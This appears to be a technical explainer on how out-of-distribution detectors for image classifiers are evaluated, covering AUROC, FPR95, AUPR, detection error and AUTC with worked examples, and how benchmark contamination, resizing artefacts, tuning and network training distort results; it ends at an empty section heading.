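Suppose a detector gives these scores to 20 ID images and 10 OOD images:

- ID: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.30
- OOD: 0.965, 0.85, 0.72, 0.62, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20

With a threshold of 0.90, the detector accepts ten ID images and one OOD image. The TPR is 50% and the FPR is 10%. A lower threshold lets in more of both:

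| Threshold | ID images accepted | TPR | OOD images accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 15 | 75% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 17 | 85% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 19 | 95% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 100% | 9 | 90% |

Each row is a point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up by 5 percentage points each time it passes an ID score and right by 10 each time it passes an OOD score. A perfect detector's curve rises straight to the top left corner before it moves right. Random scores give a curve close to the diagonal.

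The AUROC is the area under this curve. Each OOD image adds a column one tenth wide, and the column's height is the share of ID images that score higher than that image. The area is therefore the share of all ID–OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The 20 ID images and 10 OOD images form 200 pairs. Three ID images score higher than the OOD image at 0.965, and 12, 16 and 18 score higher than the next three. For each of the five OOD images from 0.55 to 0.35 the count is 19, and for the last it is 20. These counts add up to 164, so the AUROC is 164/200, or 0.82.

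A pair of images with tied scores counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Ties can occur with softmax probabilities, which a computer may round to exactly 1. If a classifier were 100% confident on every image, familiar or not, its AUROC would be 50%. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) defines a conservative version that gives no credit for ties and would be 0% in this case. The two versions gave the same figures for the models in that paper.

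The FPR95 threshold must let the detector accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so it is set at the nineteenth-highest ID score, 0.60. Four of the ten OOD images score higher, so the FPR95 is 40%.

Now suppose the ID image at 0.60 scored 0.36 instead. It then scores higher than only two OOD images, down from six, so four of the 200 pairs change and the AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.80. But the threshold has to drop to 0.36 to keep 19 ID images, so eight OOD images now pass and the FPR95 doubles from 40% to 80%.

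The lowest ID score, 0.30, has no such influence. It could fall to zero without changing the FPR95, because the detector may reject one ID image anyway. The order of the ID images above the threshold doesn't matter either. The FPR95 depends on the 5th percentile of the ID scores and on how many OOD images score above it.

With only ten OOD images, each one also changes the FPR95 by ten percentage points. If the true rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ randomly sampled OOD images, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

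$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.4$ and ten images, the standard error of the FPR95 is 15 percentage points. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark with 655 OOD images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, gives a maximum of 1.95 points for a set of its size. To check the formula, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger OOD datasets in their comparison. The standard deviation of the FPR95 across subsets of the same dataset was 1.39 to 1.80 points, while the FPR95 varied by 12.7 to 16.4 points between datasets. The formula treats the threshold as fixed, so it leaves out the error from estimating the threshold on a sample of ID images.

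### From AUROC to FPR95

To see how the measures are related when neither group has unusual outliers, suppose the OOD and ID scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and $d$, respectively, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The AUROC is the probability that a random ID score exceeds a random OOD score, which is the same as the probability that their difference is positive. The difference has a mean of $d$ and a variance of $1+1=2$, so

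$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For the FPR95, 95% of the ID scores must lie above the threshold. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the threshold at $d-1.645$. The share of OOD scores above this threshold is

$$\text{FPR95} = 1-\Phi(d-1.645) = \Phi(1.645-d)$$

If the threshold accepts 99% of ID images instead of 95%, 2.326 replaces 1.645. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a paper on an image dataset for testing detectors, recommends also reporting this stricter measure, FPR99.

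| AUROC | Distance $d$ | FPR95 | FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% | 17% |

At an AUROC of 0.95, a quarter of the OOD images still pass at the 95% threshold and half pass at the 99% threshold. As the AUROC rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the FPR95 falls by 20 percentage points, so small gains near the top of the AUROC scale can matter a great deal.

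The AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. These formulas therefore hold even if the raw scores do not follow bell curves, as long as one increasing function, such as a logarithm, would turn both groups into bell curves.

### What the tails do

Real scores often depart from this pattern. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 test by Liang and colleagues, the MSP had an AUROC of 95.3%, for which the formulas predict an FPR95 of 23%, but the measured FPR95 was 34.7%. ODIN came closer in the same test, with an AUROC of 99.1%, a predicted FPR95 of 4% and a measured FPR95 of 4.3%.

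A long lower tail of ID scores would explain the difference for the MSP. A classifier may give most familiar images a probability close to 1 and still be unsure about a minority. These images have little effect on the AUROC, but the threshold must be low enough to accept most of them. To model this, let the OOD scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and keep 1 for the ID scores. The formulas become

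$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting $\sigma=0.4$ and $d=1.80$ gives an AUROC of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 35% at the 95% threshold, almost exactly the measured values. Score distributions with other shapes could produce the same two numbers, but the example shows that a wider spread of ID scores than OOD scores is enough to produce them.

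The most extreme case in the 2017 results is a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 tested on Gaussian noise. The MSP had an AUROC of 84.3% but an FPR95 of 99.2%, which is worse than the 95% expected from random scores. This can happen if the noise images all get similar scores. For example, if they all had the same score, with 16% of the ID images below it and 84% above, the AUROC would be 84%. But any threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images would be below the noise score, so every noise image would pass. A threshold slightly above that score would reject all the noise and 16% of the ID images.

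Newer results also show that two methods can be far apart in AUROC but close in FPR95, or the reverse. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a comparison of ODIN with OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's 2015 method, which adds an "unknown" class to the softmax. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ODIN had the higher AUROC on one of the six OOD test sets, 95.3% compared with 90.5%, but the FPR95s were nearly equal, at 23.8% for ODIN and 23.3% for OpenMax. Averaged over all six sets, the AUROCs were less than three points apart, at 86.3% for ODIN and 89.0% for OpenMax, but the FPR95s were almost 30 points apart, at 63.8% for ODIN and 34.3% for OpenMax.

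### Precision, recall and the mix of images

The AUROC and FPR95 treat the two groups separately, so doubling the number of OOD images does not change either measure on average. Precision depends on both groups. It is the share of positives that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Researchers plot precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. In the example with thirty scores, a threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 ID and 4 OOD images. With ID as the positive class, precision is 19/23, or 83%, and recall is 95%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision across all levels of recall.

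Researchers often compute this area twice. AUPR-In treats ID images as positives, so precision is the fraction of accepted images that are ID. AUPR-Out treats OOD images as positives, so precision is the fraction of rejected images that are OOD. At the same threshold of 0.60, the detector rejects six OOD images and one ID image, so with OOD images as positives, precision is 6/7, or 86%, and recall is 60%.

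Suppose the test set had ten copies of every OOD image and the scores stayed the same. At the threshold of 0.60, 40 OOD images would pass alongside the 19 ID images, and the precision for accepted images would fall from 83% to 32%. The detector would treat each image as before, but the areas would change:

| Test set | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ID and 10 OOD images | 82% | 40% | 88% | 73% |
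| 20 ID and 100 OOD images | 82% | 40% | 49% | 96% |

The same effect appears in real results. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) tested the MSP of a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet on iSUN, a set of 8,925 scene photographs, and on a combined set of about 49,000 images from iSUN and four other collections. Both tests used the same 10,000 ID images. Between iSUN and the combined set, AUROC changed little (92.8% and 92.9%), as did FPR95 (36.7% and 36.1%), but AUPR-In fell from 92.6% to 73.3% and AUPR-Out rose from 91.1% to 98.1%.

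A random detector has an AUROC of 50% on any test set, but its AUPR equals the share of positives. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used one OOD image for every five ID images and treated OOD as the positive class, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%. Its CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUPR of 59.2% with the MSP. Liang and colleagues (2017) reported an AUPR-Out of 93.8% for the MSP on CIFAR-10, using equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The networks and OOD images also differed, but much of the gap could come from the different ratios of ID to OOD images.

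*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) avoids this difficulty by fixing the proportion of OOD inputs, though it tests detectors for software agents that learn by trial and error, not for image classifiers. It pairs each score recorded during a fault with one fault-free score from the same point in time, which makes the two groups equal in size and gives random scores an AUPR of about 50%. Without this pairing, random scores would reach about 67%, because most of each test run comes after the fault begins. Equal groups make results easier to compare, but the resulting precision applies only where half of the inputs are OOD.

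Sources do not use the names "AUPR-IN" and "AUPR-OUT" consistently. The documentation of the software library pytorch-ood lists an AUPR-IN of 2.52% and an AUPR-OUT of 94.85% for the MSP on ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O has 2,000 OOD images, compared with 50,000 ID images in ImageNet's validation set. With these numbers, the area with ID as the positive class could not fall below about 85% even if every OOD image scored higher than every ID image. The 2.52% must therefore treat OOD images as positives, the reverse of DeVries and Taylor's usage. The AUROC of 28.64% is far below chance because ImageNet-O was built from images that a classifier had confidently mislabelled.

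### Detection error

Detection error combines the two kinds of mistake into one number. Liang and colleagues calculate it at the 95% threshold and assume that ID and OOD images are equally common:

$$P_e = 0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR} = 2.5\% + \frac{\text{FPR95}}{2}$$

An FPR95 of 34.7% corresponds to a detection error of 19.9%, and ODIN's FPR95 of 4.3% corresponds to 4.7%. Detection error at the 95% threshold adds no information to the FPR95. It ranks detectors in the same order, but the differences between them are half as large. A perfect detector still has an error of 2.5%, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID images even when ID and OOD scores do not overlap.

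DeVries and Taylor use the same name for the lowest error at any threshold:

$$P_e^{\min} = \min_{\tau}\Big\{0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}(\tau)) + 0.5\,\text{FPR}(\tau)\Big\}$$

For the thirty scores, the error at the 95% threshold is 22.5%. The lowest error is 20%, at a threshold of 0.65, where the detector rejects 10% of the ID images and accepts 30% of the OOD images. If the ID score of 0.60 drops to 0.36, the error at the 95% threshold rises to 42.5%, while the lowest error stays at 20%. The lowest error is therefore less sensitive to a few ID images with low scores, but it assumes that the developer can find the best threshold for the OOD images in the test.

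The fixed-threshold and minimum versions of detection error can differ greatly. In DeVries and Taylor's 2018 tests, the MSP of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet had an FPR95 of 44.9% on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures. They reported a detection error of 12.8%, whereas the fixed-threshold formula gives 25%. Only the minimum version can give values below 2.5%, such as the 1.8% they reported for their own method on one set of scene photographs.

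Both definitions remain in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines the FPR at the 95% threshold almost word for word as Liang and colleagues do, but defines detection error as a minimum. The `detectors` software library provides both versions and lets the user change the assumed share of ID images. If 90% of images are ID, the thirty-score detector's error at the 95% threshold falls from 22.5% to 8.5%, because its 40% error rate on OOD images is weighted by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

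### Which class is positive

"FPR95" can also stand for two quantities. Usually ID is the positive class, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector misses. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD images.

For the thirty scores, the first quantity is 40%. For the second, the detector has to reject all ten OOD images, because rejecting nine would be only 90%. The threshold must therefore be just above 0.965, and 17 of the 20 ID images fall below it, so the rate is 85%. Lowering the ID score of 0.60 to 0.36 doubles the first quantity to 80% but does not affect the second. Lowering the OOD score of 0.965 to 0.855 reduces the second quantity from 85% to 40% and leaves the first at 40%.

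Readers can't tell from the AUROC which class a paper treats as positive. Swapping the positive class and reversing the score's direction leaves the same pairs in the right order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The two versions of FPR95 are equal when the ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, but not in general. In the example with unequal spreads ($\sigma=0.4$, $d=1.80$), FPR95 is 35% with ID as the positive class and 13% with OOD as the positive class.

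Early papers already disagreed about which class to treat as positive. In 2017, Liang and colleagues treated ID as the positive class. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues treated OOD as positive and defined the measure as the probability that an ID example "raises a false alarm". For the MSP on CIFAR-10, they reported that an average of 34.9% of ID images were rejected over several OOD sets. The 34.7% reported in 2017 is almost equal, but it measures the share of OOD images accepted.

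While developing a classifier for ships and buoys, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues found that papers on OOD detection cite one another but switch between the two calculations without saying so (*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, 2023). They list Hendrycks and colleagues' paper among those that treat OOD as positive. Their examples of the opposite convention include the papers that introduced the energy score and VOS, a method that trains a network on artificial outliers generated from its features.

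Their own tests in 2023 reported both versions. The table gives results for VOS on a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet:

| OOD images | FPR95, ID positive (OOD images accepted) | FPR95, OOD positive (ID images rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 46.3% | 66.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 38.2% | 52.0% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Average of six sets | 24.0% | 27.7% |

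Neither version is always higher, so there is no simple way to convert one to the other. The choice also affects how large an improvement appears. With ID as positive, VOS lowered the average from 51.7% for an ordinary Wide ResNet to 24.0%, a drop of more than half. With OOD as positive, the average fell only from 30.8% to 27.7%, about a tenth.

In sorting the literature, Becktor and colleagues mistakenly write that Liang and colleagues report the TNR@TPR95, when the paper by Liang and colleagues reports the FPR. Becktor and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues on detecting new categories. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it for the version with OOD as positive, while Becktor and colleagues list it under the opposite convention.

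Papers from 2026 still differ on which errors the measure counts. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous scores and count the fault-free scores that also trigger an alarm. They cite Liang and colleagues as an example of this commonly reported measure, but Liang and colleagues set the threshold on ID images. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which tests detectors on graphs, also defines FPR95 as the rate at which a detector mistakes ID samples for OOD. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) instead counts the OOD images that the detector accepts.

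Software can introduce the same error without the user noticing. The library probly treats OOD as the positive class and assumes that higher scores mean OOD. It uses the first threshold at which the true positive rate is at least 95%, which gives the 85% in the thirty-score example. Reversing the sign of the score is not enough to get the other version, because the threshold must also come from the ID images.

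A more explicit name would prevent most of these mistakes. Averly and Chao write FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD stands for images of new classes, and note that other papers often shorten it to FPR95. The longer name shows which images set the threshold and which images the detector wrongly accepts.

### The area under the threshold curve

AUROC and FPR95 do not measure how far apart the scores of ID and OOD images are. Suppose one detector gives every ID image 0.52 and every OOD image 0.51, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a perfect AUROC and an FPR95 of 0%. But if the scores of OOD images rose by 0.02 after deployment, a threshold set midway between the two groups would accept every OOD image with the first detector and still reject them all with the second.

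*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, proposes a measure that takes this gap into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It uses scores between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning "more like OOD", and treats OOD as the positive class. The false positive rate at a threshold $t$ is then the share of ID images that score at least $t$, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of OOD images that score lower. The researchers plot both rates against $t$ and average the two areas:

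$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right)$$

The ideal value is 0, which requires a score of 0 for every ID image and 1 for every OOD image.

The formula has a simpler form. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the FPR curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the FNR curve is 1 minus the mean OOD score. If $\bar u_{\text{ID}}$ and $\bar u_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two means, then

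$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1-(\bar u_{\text{OOD}}-\bar u_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

The AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two means. It is 0.1 for the detector with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. For the detector with scores of 0.52 and 0.51 it is 0.495, almost as bad as the 0.5 for equal means. In the 2023 comparison, the model with the worst AUTC had an AUROC above 95%. The AUTC also avoids the confusion over which class is positive, because swapping the classes only exchanges the two areas.

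The main objection to the AUTC is that it depends on the scale of the score. If a developer halves every score and the threshold, the detector makes the same decisions. For the thirty scores, this leaves the AUROC at 0.82 and the FPR95 at 40%, but the AUTC worsens from 0.364 to 0.432. ODIN's high temperature has a similar effect. It pushes all softmax scores for a ten-class network close to 0.1, which makes the difference between the means tiny even when the ranking improves.

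Computing the AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, but energy scores and feature distances have no fixed range and need to be rescaled first. If the lowest and highest test scores set the range, a single image with an extreme score can compress all the other scores into a narrow interval and make the AUTC worse. A comparison between the MSP and the energy score may then depend partly on the rescaling.

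The AUTC also reflects the tails of the score distributions poorly because it averages over all thresholds, giving those that would reject nearly every ID image the same weight as those a developer might choose. When the ID score of 0.60 moves to 0.36, the FPR95 doubles, but the AUTC rises only from 0.364 to 0.370.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes the AUTC alongside the AUROC and FPR95. It notes that the AUTC, by design, does not measure whether the classifier labels ID images correctly. The AUROC and FPR95 have the same limitation when all ID images count as positives. The viyog software library reports the two areas of the AUTC separately as well as their average, so a user can see whether a poor value comes mainly from the ID scores or the OOD scores.

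## How the choice of test images changes the result

A detector can do well on one set of OOD images and badly on another. In its original CIFAR-10 tests in 2017, ODIN clearly beat the MSP. In 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5* compared the two on another CIFAR-10 network with different OOD images, and the MSP did better. The MSP had an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD images and 90.7% on far-OOD images, while ODIN had 82.9% and 88.0%. Some of the early test sets had faults that favoured particular detectors. Rankings also change when researchers switch to another network, retrain the same one or add more classes.

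### From CIFAR to ImageNet

Early papers mostly used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. The OOD images came from collections of larger photographs, such as Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN, which researchers cropped or shrank to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, OpenOOD v1.5 uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets because they also show specific objects. Its far-OOD sets are MNIST's handwritten digits, street numbers from SVHN, textures, and scenes from Places365.

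ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand known classes. The table lists the OOD sets that OpenOOD v1.5 uses with ImageNet, along with their published sizes.

| Test set | What it contains | Group |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, chosen to be close to known classes | Near-OOD |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each checked by hand for known objects | Near-OOD |
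| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | Far-OOD |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as stripes | Far-OOD |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs that annotators judged to be OOD | Far-OOD |

These sets were still in use in 2026, for example in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), grouped OOD sets by whether they differed from the ID data in appearance as well as in class. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it is hard to say which new classes are similar to them, so OpenOOD v1.5 groups the ImageNet OOD sets by how hard they are to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead measures distances between datasets with CLIP.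 For CIFAR-10, this method put street numbers in a middle group and left only textures and scenes in the far group.

The ranking of scores changed along with the selection of ImageNet test sets. In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) had the best near-OOD result for ImageNet, an AUROC of 80.8%, according to *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023). In OpenOOD v1.5, KNN had an AUROC of 71.1% on a ResNet-50, and 14 of the 18 other scores that work on an already trained network did better, including the MSP at 76.0%.

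### Known classes among the OOD images

Many supposed OOD images show an object on the classifier's label list. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues visually inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD sets for ImageNet, leaving out unclear cases. The table gives the share of images that showed an object on the list for eight of the sets.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
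| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet classes under another name. For example, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and many of the striped texture images show zebras.

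Such images count as errors when a detector correctly accepts them. Let $c$ be the share of test images with a known object, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $f$ its false positive rate on truly new classes. The measured rate is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

On Species, where $c=0.57$, a worse detector can get a lower measured rate. For example, a hypothetical detector that accepts 90% of the images with known objects and 20% of the others has a measured rate of 59.9%. A second that accepts 50% of the images with known objects and 30% of the others is worse at both tasks, but its measured rate is 41.4%.

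Bitterwolf and colleagues found real cases of this kind. One picture showed a flying fox, a bat that is not among ImageNet's classes, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it. The test counted only the transformer's answer as a mistake.

Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the vision transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with the MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The known objects in the contaminated images had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's advantage over the MSP look smaller.

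Contamination also limits the AUROC. If OOD test images with known objects score like ordinary ID images, they rank below a random ID image half the time, so even a perfect detector reaches only $1-c/2$, where $c$ is the fraction of OOD test images with known objects. This limit is about 79% for SSB-Hard, so the 72.6% that Karmacharya and colleagues reported on it in 2026 may be closer to the practical maximum than it seems. However, a detector can exceed the limit by missing small known objects in the background.

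To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed a known object, even partly. They also left out doubtful classes such as the Sumatran orangutan, which is a different species from the one in ImageNet's definition of "orangutan" but which many people would still call an orangutan.

An average over the cleaned set, NINCO, can hide high error rates on individual classes, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class. Their best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, had an FPR95 of 98% for the Galápagos fur seal, which the classifier often labelled a sea lion, and 84% for doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

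The CIFAR tests also used out-of-distribution images that overlapped with CIFAR's own classes, so OpenOOD v1.5 removes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. It takes these corrections from the semantically coherent benchmarks that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which sort images by what they show, regardless of the dataset they come from.

ID test sets can also contain new classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* starts from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators examined each image using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. The annotators identified 655 images as OOD, found known objects in 962 and left 980 undecided. One of the 655, originally labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison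 barb, which is a freshwater fish.

These 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, so they have little effect on a threshold computed from it. They are unusually difficult OOD test images. On EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, the lowest FPR95 among 21 detection scores was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO. But people mistook each of these images for a known class when they built ImageNet, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The OOD images a classifier receives in use may therefore be much easier to detect.

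### Traces of resizing

Shrinking a photograph leaves traces that depend on the method. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 100. Keeping every second pixel produces a row of zeros, whereas averaging each pair produces a row of 50s. In a photograph, dropping pixels makes edges jagged, and averaging makes them softer. If the ID and OOD images were shrunk by different methods, a detector can separate them without any information about the classes.

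OpenOOD v1.5 excludes the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from 2017 because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. The effect of these artefacts is hard to isolate, but one comparison suggests that it could be large. In Hsu and colleagues' 2020 test, DeConf-C with a small change to the image rejected twice as many of the resized Tiny ImageNet images as the MSP did. In OpenOOD v1.5, which lists the method as G-ODIN, its near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 89.1%, about one point above the MSP's. The networks and measures differ, and the near-OOD average also includes CIFAR-100, so the artefacts explain at most part of the difference between the two results.

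A researcher can check for this problem by shrinking photographs of known classes the same way the OOD images were shrunk. If the detector rejects these too, it is responding to the resizing. Fi-ImageNet-1k largely avoids the problem because its ID and OOD images come from the same validation set.

### Tuning on the test's own OOD data

Many detectors have settings that researchers must choose, such as ODIN's temperature. If they choose the ones that work best on the test images, part of the result is luck. ODIN's developers tuned it on separate images, but these came from the same sources as the test images, which can still be a large advantage. ODIN rejected 92.4% of resized Tiny ImageNet images with this kind of tuning, and 51.9% without it in Hsu and colleagues' 2020 test.

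OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside OOD images for tuning and requires their classes to differ from those in the test. The tuning set is 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images in 20 classes for CIFAR, and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. This is much stricter than tuning on the test classes, but the tuning images still share a source with some of the test images, because the rest of Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O remain in the test.

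Training on extra images raises the same problem. In the 2022 version, the OOD training and test images had overlapping classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 removes the class overlap, but the images can still share a source. For CIFAR-100, the training images for Outlier Exposure and the Tiny ImageNet pictures in the near-OOD test both come from ImageNet. Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% with MSP to 88.3%, but the far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. The shared source may explain some of the larger near-OOD gain.

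### Rankings that depend on the network

Retraining the same network can change which score is best, even when the test images stay the same. In 2023, Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. Accuracy hardly varied (mean 92.7%, standard deviation 0.3 points). They then tested seven scores, six of which are in the table, on SVHN's street numbers and on CIFAR-100. LOF, the local outlier factor, compares how densely the training images lie around a new image with how densely they lie around its neighbours.

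| Score | SVHN: mean AUROC | SVHN: gap between best and worst run | CIFAR-100: mean AUROC | CIFAR-100: gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 3.3 points | 85.9% | 1.3 points |
| Maximum logit | 84.4% | 4.8 points | 87.7% | 1.3 points |
| Energy | 84.3% | 4.8 points | 87.8% | 1.3 points |
| LOF (Euclidean distance) | 83.0% | 27.8 points | 60.2% | 13.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3% | 23.0 points | 63.9% | 21.5 points |
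| KNN | 76.8% | 50.0 points | 64.3% | 24.1 points |

KNN ranked anywhere from best to worst on SVHN, depending on the seed. A paper that trained only one network could therefore have reported it as the best method or the worst. The scores based on logits were much more stable. On CIFAR-100, energy ranked first, the maximum logit second and the MSP third in all ten runs. Szyc and colleagues suggest that distance scores vary more because they model the training data in about 2,000 dimensions with only 5,000 images per class.

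The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. The MSP had the highest mean AUROC on SVHN, but at the 95% threshold it rejected an average of 25.5% of the SVHN images, compared with 37.7% for LOF, as Szyc and colleagues report in their supplement.

Other details of training had similar effects. Three public versions of a ResNet with about a hundred layers had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the maximum logit's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. With MixUp, a training method that blends pairs of images, the energy score's AUROC fell to 29.1%, far below chance, while the MSP's reached 88.6%. By contrast, drawing a different random sample of 10,000 OOD images from the same dataset changed the AUROC by no more than 1.5 points. Error bars that reflect only the number of test images would therefore leave out nearly all of the variation due to training.

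These experiments used small images, but training also matters on ImageNet. ASH modifies the features before computing the energy score. In OpenOOD v1.5, its near-OOD AUROC on a standard ResNet-50 was 2.2 points higher than the MSP's. Training the same architecture with AugMix, which combines several altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by 4.0 points. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates such effects by testing 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 models that were trained differently.

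The network's architecture can also affect whether a detector rejects blank images. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on plain black, white and grey images. It rejected all of them with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but accepted all of them with a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The MSP rejected them all on the same ConvNeXt. Such images can easily occur when a camera fails or something covers the lens.

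The number of classes may matter too. In 2023, OpenOOD v1.5 used the same OOD sets for a 200-class subset of ImageNet and for all 1,000 classes. On the near-OOD sets, the MSP was one point ahead of ASH with 200 classes and two points behind with 1,000. But the smaller task used a ResNet-18 and the larger one a ResNet-50, so the number of classes was not the only difference.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied this question more directly. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their measures, AURC and AUGRC, are based on the errors that remain as a detector accepts more images, so the values cannot be compared with AUROC or FPR95. They used statistical tests to find groups of scores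 that were about equally good, rather than a single best one.

On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were among the best methods for near-OOD images. Methods based on the position of the features did better with more distant images and more classes. On the vision transformer, the best methods consistently included GradNorm and one that measures how well a compressed description can reproduce an image's features. GradNorm improved as the number of classes grew, while the reconstruction method was stronger with few classes.

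Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an image through the network many times, each time with some units randomly switched off, and combines the results. The best method with dropout beat the best one without it on only one of nine test sets for CIFAR-10, but on all nine for Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that dropout helps when there are many classes. The CIFAR-100 results support this less, because dropout won on five of nine test sets with the broad classes and the same number with the fine classes. Tiny ImageNet's images also differ from CIFAR's, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

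### Scores in 2026

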